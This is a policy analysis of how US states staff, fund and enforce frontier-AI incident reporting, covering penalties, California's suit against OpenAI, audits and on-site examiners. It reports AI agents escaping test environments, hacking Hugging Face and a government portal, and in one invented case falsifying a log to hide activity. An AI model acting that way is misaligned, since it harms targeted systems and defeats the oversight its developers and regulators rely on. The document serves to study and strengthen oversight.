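New York charges each large frontier developer a pro rata share of the DFS office's operating costs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If five developers split $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $2.1 million. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller percentage for the biggest developers.

California proposed to pay for its SB 53 posts from general taxation, although the state normally charges an industry enough to cover the cost of regulating it, as its Legislative Analyst noted in the same budget agenda when discussing firearms. A fee would suit frontier AI because the office needs staff even in a year when nothing goes wrong. Fines are less dependable. California keeps penalties from unfair competition cases in a fund that the Attorney General can spend on consumer protection, but the state borrowed $280 million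 from it over two years, and the budget projected that its balance would fall to $1.9 million in 2026–27.

### How many analysts the work takes

The number of analysts an agency needs depends on four quantities:

analysts = developers × incidents per developer × hours per incident ÷ hours an analyst works in a year.

Suppose five developers each report 80 incidents a year, each incident takes 40 hours to review, and an analyst has 1,800 working hours a year after holidays and training. The agency would need 16,000 hours of review a year, or about nine analysts. If each developer reported only 27 incidents, it would need 5,400 hours, or three analysts.

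The figures of 80 and 27 come from California's complaint against OpenAI. Other developers may have more or fewer incidents, and the incidents may not all have happened in one year. Most of them probably fall below SB 53's reporting threshold. The table adds the thresholds from the earlier near-miss example, in which monitoring at each company flags 10,000 unusual actions a year.

| What each developer reports | Reports per developer | Hours of review | Analysts |
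|---|---|---|---|
| One critical safety incident | 1 | 200 | 0.1 |
| Near misses, strict threshold | 14 | 2,800 | 1.6 |
| Incidents OpenAI made public | 27 | 5,400 | 3 |
| Incidents OpenAI acknowledged | 80 | 16,000 | 9 |
| Near misses, moderate threshold | 108 | 21,600 | 12 |
| Every unusual action | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,111 |

The reporting threshold affects staffing needs far more than any plausible error in the estimated hours. Two analysts may be enough for California's present law, which could produce only a handful of reports a year, but they would not be enough for the law the state is now considering. In September 2026 Newsom asked for ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two analysts have a combined 3,600 hours a year. If they spend 20 hours on each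 of 20 quarterly summaries, they have time left for 80 incident reports from the whole industry, or 16 per developer.

Some reports need less than 40 hours. If an analyst spent 15 minutes on each of the 50,000 unusual actions and 40 hours on each of the 50 serious ones, the total would be 14,500 hours, or about eight analysts. But that assumes an analyst can recognise a serious incident in 15 minutes, and they probably wouldn't have recognised the one in the invented March report that quickly. AI tools could also shorten the work. Halving the time per incident would halve the number of analysts needed, provided the tools don't miss what the agent was trying to hide.

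Averages also don't show when reports arrive. An agency might receive nothing for a month and then three urgent reports on a Friday evening. Keeping one specialist on duty day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or nearly five people, which is more than the whole team in half the rows of the table. An emergency agency can avoid some of this extra staffing because it already has people on duty at night who can call a specialist at home.

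### Skills and secure systems

A team of nine needs people with different skills. The table shows one way to divide the roles, though the exact numbers are a matter of judgement.

| Role | What this person has to judge | Team of nine | Team of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake officer | Whether a report is complete and who must see it today | 2 | 1 |
| Machine learning engineer | Whether the company's explanation fits the model's behaviour | 3 | 1 |
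| Security investigator | What an agent or intruder reached, and whether the logs are genuine | 2 | 1 |
| Biosecurity specialist | Whether a model's answer would really help someone make a pathogen | 1 | Borrowed |
| Lawyer | What the company had to report, and what the agency may demand or share | 1 | Borrowed |

Cal OES might receive only enough reports to occupy one person, but no one person has the skills for all five jobs. The biosecurity specialist is the hardest to justify full-time because months may pass between relevant cases, yet a mistake in one of those cases could kill the most people.

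The office also needs secure facilities, because a hostile government could use incident reports from every frontier developer to learn which safeguards fail and how. California law already requires Cal OES to protect internal-use summaries from unauthorised access, according to the text at Counsel Stack. In practice, that means separate storage for each company's files, a record of who opens them, and computers without internet access for examining logs. Analysts will also want an AI model to search those logs, but the best models belong to the companies under review. An open-weight model on the agency's own machines would be weaker but would not send one developer's secrets to another.

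Cal OES expected to finish a new 911 system by 2022, but it paused the work in late 2024 after reports of lost and misrouted calls and now expects to finish in 2030. The state has spent $456.6 million on the system since 2019. A portal for a few companies is far simpler, and Cal OES already runs one, but legislators have good reason to ask for an outside security test before trusting it with the most sensitive reports.

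### The powers the agencies lack

Even a well-staffed office can do little if a company refuses to answer its questions. The state AI laws don't expressly give any of the three receiving agencies the powers below, though California's Attorney General has some of them under general state law.

| Power | When an agency would need it | Cal OES, DFS office and Illinois agency | California Attorney General |
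|---|---|---|---|
| Demand records | The company sends a summary instead of the logs | No express power | Yes, by subpoena |
| Question staff | The logs and the company's account disagree | No express power | Yes, by subpoena |
| Test a model | Nobody outside the company can repeat its experiment | No express power | Only with consent or a court's help |
| Order containment | A dangerous model is still running | No express power | Must ask a court |

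The Attorney General can use these powers to investigate a suspected violation, but an alarming event may not break the law. In that case Cal OES can ask the company to act, but LawAI finds that Cal OES has no clear power to compel a change. LawAI recommends that the two offices work closely together and that both get access to specialist expertise. They could start by sharing an engineer, who would help Cal OES recognise which cases deserve a subpoena and help the Attorney General's lawyers decide which logs to subpoena.

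New York's office may be able to go further than Cal OES, because it can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act "as needed" and Cal OES has no such broad authority. A National Law Review article on an earlier version of the Act predicted that DFS would treat AI developers much as it treats banks under its cybersecurity regulation, with detailed document requests and thorough reviews. DFS could plausibly write a rule requiring developers to keep their logs for a year and answer follow-up questions about an incident. A rule allowing it to test or shut down a model would be much easier to challenge in court, because the legislature never granted that power.

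California may soon give its officials the last of the four powers, the power to halt a model. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended allowing this when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once and a court would review it afterwards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works, and Cal OES would investigate after each order. The legislature has not yet acted on the proposal.

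The power to order a shutdown would make the shortage of staff more dangerous. Officials who can't check a company's account would have to choose between trusting it and shutting down a product that hospitals and businesses may rely on. They could easily err in either direction, so the state should hire engineers before it grants this power.

Other proposals would give state agencies more power. A second version of the RAISE Act would let New York regulators look more closely at how companies develop their models (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*). A proposed California ballot initiative, summarised by the state's Legislative Analyst’s Office, would create a commission that could investigate and audit companies and issue emergency orders. Registration fees and annual charges on the companies would help pay for it.

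### National institutes

National AI bodies started with very different resources. In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. In 2024 the European Commission planned for more than 140 staff in its AI Office, and Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These figures date from when these bodies were starting, so they are a fair comparison for state offices that are starting now. New York's $10.4 million is close to CAISI's 2024 maximum, and Cal OES's $618,000 is about 6% of it.

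The British institute and CAISI test models and develop ways of testing them, which takes researchers and a lot of computing power. The EU AI Office also enforces a law across 27 countries. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. A large budget does not by itself give an agency the right to inspect a company, and the British institute has relied on developers' agreement for access to unreleased models. A state that only wants to review incident reports needs far fewer than 140 people. If it wants to run its own tests on every new frontier model, the national bodies are a better guide to the cost than the table of analysts above.

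### Ways to fill the gap

California's proposals work out at roughly $260,000 to $310,000 a year per post, which presumably has to cover equipment and overheads as well as salary. At the lower figure, nine analysts would cost about $2.4 million a year. Funding at this level could attract good lawyers and security investigators, but a leading machine learning researcher can earn many times as much at a frontier company. Most reviews need only a competent engineer who can read logs and design a fair test, and such engineers are easier to find. Some will accept lower pay because they want the public role, though many will probably leave after a few years.

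A state could borrow staff on secondment for a year or two. Frontier developers have the most knowledgeable people, but someone on leave from Anthropic, perhaps still holding its shares, should not read OpenAI's confidential reports or judge Anthropic's. Universities and national laboratories are safer sources. Permanent staff who hope to work for a developer later can also have conflicts of interest. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and gave the company's response to California's November recommendations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An agency could require staff to sell their shares and wait a year before joining a company whose files they have read, but stricter rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

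New York is relying heavily on universities. Its Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University will draw on more than 80 scientists and the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. The centre will help the DFS office review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Many of the scientists presumably have other jobs and will not review frameworks full-time. The centre can also study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. It therefore cannot study the unreleased models behind the worst incident so far.

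The centre's money comes from a $30 million gift and $25 million from the state university system. Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, led the group of donors and chairs Empire AI's board, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*. Bloomberg is not a frontier developer, so the gift is less worrying than one from OpenAI would be. The centre should still publish a full list of its donors and any grants its scientists receive from AI companies.

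A small panel of academics costs less than a staffed office. Three of the four outside experts who advised on California's November recommendations are professors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such a panel can help set thresholds or review a difficult case afterward, but it can't staff an office during an emergency.

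An agency can hire an evaluation firm as a contractor for a single case, which is useful when the case needs rare expertise, such as in biosecurity. But the firms with the right skills mostly work with the developers, and they might be reluctant to embarrass a company whose cooperation they will need later. Rif Saurous of the nonprofit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

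The White House's AI Action Plan calls for a centre to share intelligence about AI threats, linking CAISI with the National Cyber Director, according to ML Strategies. Its warnings could help a state recognise an attack it had not seen before. But states can't count on the federal government for staff. Federal officials vetting models are short of experts themselves, and President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

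**Sharing staff between states** looks like the best value, because the same few developers will report to all three. If each developer reported 80 incidents and each state reviewed them all separately, the states would need 27 analysts in total, whereas a joint team would need nine. A joint team could also afford a full-time biosecurity specialist. States already cooperate in similar ways. Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, created in 1996, they lend each other crews and equipment during disasters, and the state that receives the help pays for it afterwards. Cal OES also sponsors public bodies' membership of a multi-state centre that shares information about cyber threats.

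Confidentiality is the main obstacle to sharing incident reports between states. New York's office can send reports to other government bodies at its discretion. California's list of permitted recipients includes "appropriate state agencies", which may mean only California's own. California's legislature could remove this uncertainty by adding other states' AI offices to the list.

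## Penalising missing, late or false reports

The agency that receives the filings can't fine a developer for hiding an incident or filing a false summary. The state's Attorney General has to sue, and a court decides whether the developer broke the law and how much it should pay.

### From a breach to a penalty

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows civil penalties against large frontier developers for four kinds of failure. New York copied the list almost word for word.

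| Failure | What the Attorney General must show | What the company is likely to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate document | The law required it, and the company did not publish or send a compliant version | Whether a vague document is "compliant" |
| Missing or late incident report | The event was a critical safety incident, and the company missed the deadline | Whether the event met the definition, and when the company discovered it |
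| False statement | The statement was materially false or misleading, and concerned catastrophic risk or the framework | Whether the company made it in good faith and with good reason |
| Broken framework | The framework contained a commitment, and the company did not keep it | What the commitment meant |

The clause doesn't require that the company intended to break the law. It doesn't mention late reports separately, but a company that files after the deadline has not reported "as required".

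Late reporting is the easiest of these violations to prove. A company that reports on day 20 has documented its own breach of California's 15-day deadline, whereas if it never reports, the state has to find the incident. SB 53 ties the fine to the severity of the violation, so a court could fine a late reporter less, but the law doesn't guarantee a reduction for coming forward.

False reports are harder to penalise than missing or late ones. In the invented case from March 2027, the developer told Cal OES that its agent had only restarted a slow monitoring program, when the agent had falsified a log. To win a penalty for that statement, the Attorney General would have to show that it misled the state about how the company managed catastrophic risk. The company would answer that its staff believed the statement. The case might then depend on whether it was reasonable to make the statement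 without checking the code server's log.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the state's DFS office to consider passing incident reports and risk summaries to the Attorney General. The office itself can impose penalties only over registration, after notice and a hearing. The Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, but this would be little help to a company accused of filing nothing, because the breach is the company's own failure to report.

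Nobody else can collect these penalties. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) rules out a private right to sue over violations of the Act, and California reserves its civil penalty for actions "brought only by the Attorney General". If a developer unlawfully failed to report an attack on another company, that company could sue for its own losses under other laws but could not enforce the reporting duty. By contrast, employees who blow the whistle under SB 53 can bring their own lawsuits when a developer violates their rights, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes.

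A reasonable argument for barring private lawsuits is that companies would write even less in their confidential reports if every report could lead to one. But enforcement then depends on one elected official per state, who may be short of staff or reluctant to take on a large local employer.

### Counting violations

Both states cap penalties per violation, but neither penalty clause defines a violation. The maximum total penalty therefore depends on how violations are counted, as an accusation against OpenAI illustrates. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, the company committed to assigning each new model a risk tier for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for its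 next three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations of SB 53.

A court could count the missing tiers in several ways. The table gives the maximum fine under each, assuming the allegation is correct and New York's law had already been in force.

| How the court counts | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
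| One continuing failure | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| One per release | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| One per missing tier | 12 | $12 million | $34 million |

In the New York figures, every violation after the first counts as "subsequent" and carries a penalty of up to $3 million. The company could argue that a violation is subsequent only if a court has already penalised an earlier one, and the statute doesn't settle which reading is correct. Illinois has the same caps as New York.

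Treating each day of non-compliance as a separate violation would raise the total much further. California does this in a law on social media platforms, *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22589.3*. Under such a rule, a framework that was 100 days late could bring a penalty of $100 million instead of $1 million. SB 53's penalty clause contains no such rule, so a judge would probably hesitate to count violations by the day.

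OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and could argue that this assessment covered the same risks. The argument is plausible for cyber offence, where the two documents define the main threshold in nearly the same words. It is weak for loss of control because, as the Midas Project points out, the older framework has no such category.

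The Attorney General could test the accusation with a single request for any tier assessments OpenAI made of the three models. If OpenAI made none, it probably broke its framework. If it made them and left them out of its system cards, it may have followed the framework but failed to publish the summary of results that SB 53 requires in a transparency report.

By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53 and no formal inquiry based expressly on it, though the state may be investigating in private. The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. Bonta had also told a conference in September that he was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over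 Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

### The caps beside a developer's revenue

The next table shows how long large frontier developers of different sizes, starting at the $500 million revenue threshold, take to earn an amount equal to the maximum fine.

| Annual revenue | $1 million fine | $3 million fine | $1 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 18 hours | 2 days | 0.2% |
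| $5 billion | 1 hour 45 minutes | 5 hours | 0.02% |
| $50 billion | 11 minutes | 32 minutes | 0.002% |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would have to commit 500 violations, each drawing California's maximum fine, before the total reached 1% of a year's revenue. Even the $10 million cap in the earlier draft of SB 53 would have cost it less than two hours' revenue. A cap set as a percentage of revenue would rise as the company grew, but it would also make disputes over the number of violations far more expensive to lose.

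A judgment that a developer lied about catastrophic risk could still hurt the developer more than the fine, because customers might leave and other people might sue. But the Attorney General's lawyers have to weigh years of litigation against a sum the defendant can earn in a few hours, and they have other laws to choose from.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta used other laws for the state's first major case against a frontier developer over its safety practices. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Associated Press reported that at least eight states were already suing the company over ChatGPT's effects on users. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, this was the first state suit specifically over the cyberattacks.

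The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds on its first page, neither of them SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. Breaching another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice, so the state could still use an SB 53 violation to support the first claim. It would then collect penalties under the Unfair Competition Law instead of SB 53.

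The most likely reason for using older laws is that SB 53 did not clearly cover the attack. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the attack serious enough to meet the law's reporting threshold. The deception clause leaves room to disagree, but if the state took that position, it would have trouble suing OpenAI for failing to report.

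SB 53 also doesn't prohibit careless testing. It requires a developer to describe its precautions, take them as described and tell the truth about them. Bonta objects to the testing itself, and a nuisance claim lets him argue that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value of unsafe testing.

Some of his allegations resemble SB 53 violations. He accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own internal policies and of misleading the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments. Unlike the Unfair Competition Law, SB 53 would allow a penalty on these facts only if he showed that the policies were part of the company's published framework, or that the statements concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with that framework.

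The older laws also allow remedies other than fines, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, end the alleged nuisance, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and surrender any profits from the misconduct.

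The total civil penalty he seeks depends more on how the court counts violations than on the amount for each one, which is $2,500 per defendant. The state has named two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so each violation could cost them $5,000 in total. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single breach. But in some earlier consumer cases, California courts have counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. If a court did that here and found that 100,000 people had received one, the maximum would be $500 million.

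OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, argued that other laboratories have the same problem, denied that the company had stonewalled investigators, and said it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also said the company had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state disputes this, citing an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

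### How 27 incidents became more than 80

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public when California sued, but had admitted more than 80 to investigators. This allegation matters most for self-reporting. If the two figures count the same thing, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents.

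The two figures may not count the same thing. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times "during testing", while his office's announcement calls these cyber incidents. An agent can escape a test environment without attacking anyone, so the larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. OpenAI may also have publicly reported several related escapes as one incident, or still have been examining some of them. Its policy of disclosing incidents even when their significance is uncertain dates only from 16 September. Without a list matching the two sets of incidents, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from different definitions and how much from incidents OpenAI did not disclose.

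The larger number emerged in stages, and none of the known stages began with a report under SB 53. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and told the FBI. OpenAI says it learned of its role only after Hugging Face told it.

On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the company to preserve eleven categories of records, including those on earlier intrusions by its agents and any internal complaints about safeguards (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They warned that a court could punish OpenAI for losing evidence. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers and stop running the kind of hacking test that had led to the attack, but they did not require it to hand anything over. None of the fifteen came from California, New York or Illinois. They relied on consumer protection and data privacy laws, which suggests that a state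 can apply some pressure without a frontier AI law.

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. OpenAI promised to provide information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta alleges that the company sent only a little public material, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders describing selected incidents. But at some point during the inquiry it gave his office the figure of more than 80, which NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported was higher than the number outside researchers had found independently.

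The figure of 80 is therefore also self-reported. No inspector counted the incidents, and OpenAI's records could be missing some. This time, though, an official with the power to demand documents was asking about all of the incidents, including those OpenAI had not chosen to publish. This fits the evidence from environmental law, where companies disclosed more violations after being inspected. It is also a second reason, besides protecting the sources of tips, to ask every developer for a full list of incidents each quarter.

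Most of the other 50 or so cases probably fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. On 20 September, for instance, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. The incident might worry a regulator, particularly because OpenAI had already tightened its security, but without an injury, OpenAI had to report it only if it met the deception test.

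A better test of SB 53 would compare the list of 80 incidents with OpenAI's filings at Cal OES. For each incident missing from the filings, an investigator could ask whether the model had deceived the company and whether the incident revealed a greater catastrophic risk. If any incident met both conditions and no exception applied, the Attorney General would have a case for failure to report. If none did, legislators would learn how many losses of control their definition leaves out.

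The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. If true, this would have weakened another way officials might have learned of the incidents earlier. Bonta's office has asked anyone with information to come forward.

The lawsuit may produce the missing list. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could lead to a fuller account of what happened. If the two sides settle before trial, the public may never see it.

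## Adding audits and inspection to the reporting laws

California did not learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times until the Attorney General began asking. Legislators now want outsiders to check developers routinely, without waiting for an attack or a lawsuit. Their schemes differ mainly in how much they let outsiders see, from nothing under California's two new auditing laws to the model itself under European Union rules.

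### California's rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates the people who audit AI companies. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). These audits examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

Registered auditors may not have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that they also may not assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for the matter being audited at the same company within the past 12 months. An early draft made auditors wait a year before taking a job with a company they had audited, but the final law only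 stops them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

SB 813 adds a higher, optional credential for auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they can show expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets an IVO charge market rates to the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result.

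Neither law requires a developer to commission an audit or gives anyone the right to examine a developer. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, nevertheless said that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A developer that does commission an audit chooses and pays the auditor and receives the report. The public gets a register of auditors and a way to complain about them, which may help catch bad auditors.

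SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A 2025 draft would have presumed that the developer of a certified model was not liable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final wording refers only to whether an audit took place, not to its result, but a court would presumably want to know what the auditor found.

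### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois requires yearly audits starting on 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of a company becoming a large frontier developer if that happens later. According to the National Law Review, the auditor must have no financial conflict of interest and demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the measure.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a California bill analysis that describes the Illinois law, the auditor's report must cover:

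- whether the developer substantially complied with the Act;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over compliance;
- the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted version, and send both to the emergency agency and the Attorney General, who may also see the audit reports.

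An audit like this would be good at catching broken promises. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's internal use of the model was "large-scale" or what its autonomy tests had shown. An auditor could have asked for the usage records and the test results. But as Gallagher warned, a developer that promises very little in its framework could easily pass.

An audit's chance of uncovering hidden incidents depends on which records the auditor reads. Suppose the hypothetical company described earlier, whose monitoring flags 10,000 unusual actions a year, reports none of the ten that are serious. An auditor who reads only the company's incident file will find nothing wrong. A random sample of 1,000 of the original alerts has about a 65% chance of including at least one serious case, and reading it takes 250 hours at 15 minutes an alert. Raising the chance to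 95% takes about 2,600 alerts and 650 hours. The auditor also has to recognise the case as serious, and the monitoring has to have flagged it. The phrase "reasonably necessary" should cover the alerts, since an auditor can't check incident reporting without them, but a developer might dispute that.

### Evaluators who can test the model

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year to check their compliance and assess whether their frameworks and risk controls were adequate. Developers would have to give the verifier unredacted documents and access to staff. The results would go to a federal centre, which could refer a case to the Attorney General and would publish only aggregate findings.

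The same month, Anthropic published a proposal that would let the evaluator read the developer's unredacted risk report and use its most capable models. The developer would also have to answer the evaluator's reasonable questions. The evaluator would then publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer's estimate of each risk and whether the redactions were justified. This could reveal that a developer had underestimated what its model can do, which an audit of paperwork would probably miss.

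In 2024, Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually but thought nobody yet knew what standards to test against. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory third-party tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He compared AI models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any that failed. Aircraft certification is a less reassuring model than he suggested, because the Federal Aviation Administration left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing.

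### Examiners inside the company

A visiting evaluator can observe a company only during the visit. In September, Newsom asked his officials to consider requiring frontier companies to host an IVO permanently in their laboratories, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The request was part of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited AI agents defeating security protocols and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI. A few days earlier, Amodei had called for third-party monitoring and a slowdown in AI development. CalMatters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI say they will commit to such monitoring.

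The examiners could also be public officials. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), a draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A developer would then be unable to choose its examiner or threaten to hire a different one.

An on-site examiner has the best chance of catching an incident that the company misjudges while it is happening. When a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's hacking test on 27 June, the staff on call let the evaluation continue. An outsider who saw the same alert might have objected, or at least told the state. But the examiner would need access to live alerts and an instruction to check them, whereas the nuclear inspectors' routine did not include defect reports. Examiners who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share the staff's view of what is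 normal, which is a reason to rotate them.

### Testing by a public authority

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the EU AI Office test general-purpose models when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts to run the tests, and it can demand access to a model through a programming interface or to its source code. This power took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

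A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The developer doesn't choose the examiner, but the Office need not publish its results, so the public may not learn much. The Act's duties apply to models that a company has put on the European market, so they may not cover a research model that the company never releases, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

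The table compares how well four kinds of check would catch five failures of self-reporting. The ratings are estimates, since nobody has tried most of these checks on a frontier developer.

| Failure | Illinois audit | Evaluator with model access | Examiner on site | EU test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company breaks a promise in its framework | Likely | Likely | Likely | Only if the Office also requests records |
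| The framework promises too little | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| The company leaves an incident out of its filings | Possible, from raw logs | Possible | Likely | Unlikely |
| Nobody at the company notices an incident | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |
| The company underestimates what a model can do | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Likely |

No single check does well on every row. Testing a model is a poor way to find out whether the company reported last month's escape, and an audit of the company's records would show little about what the model could do next month.

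### California's November recommendations

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report Newsom's officials wrote in response to his order, proposes that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency instead of leaving each company to set its own. A developer could then no longer satisfy the law by writing a framework that promises almost nothing and following it.

Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and apply them throughout a model's training, development and deployment. They would have sufficient access to the models and would give regulators unredacted findings, UA.News reported. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or lacked the skill needed. The report also suggests that officials might assign evaluators to companies, according to CalMatters. Companies would apparently still pay for the audits, because the report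 proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service.

Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents, and they would have to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. OpenAI had asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. The 48-hour deadline would be stricter than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but it would make first reports less detailed. It would work better if developers also had to send a fuller report later, which SB 53 leaves optional.

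Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, so the independent red-teamer in the pathogen example would gain protection. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

The proposed emergency shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and officials would have to lift an order once the immediate danger passed. Developers would also have to show in advance that they can shut down their models. That requirement is useful even if the state never issues an order, because a company should know if it can't stop its own model.

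None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills starting 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". His pledge did not include independent verification.

### Objections to outside checks

Evaluators depend on the companies they examine. Bauer-Kahan said some had told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result would not prevent this, because an auditor can still lose next year's contract.

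Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Pooling removes the direct payment, but a company that still chooses its evaluator can pick a lenient one. Having the state assign evaluators would fix that more directly. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff and let those groups keep editorial control. If several groups examine the same model, a lenient one risks embarrassment if another is stricter.

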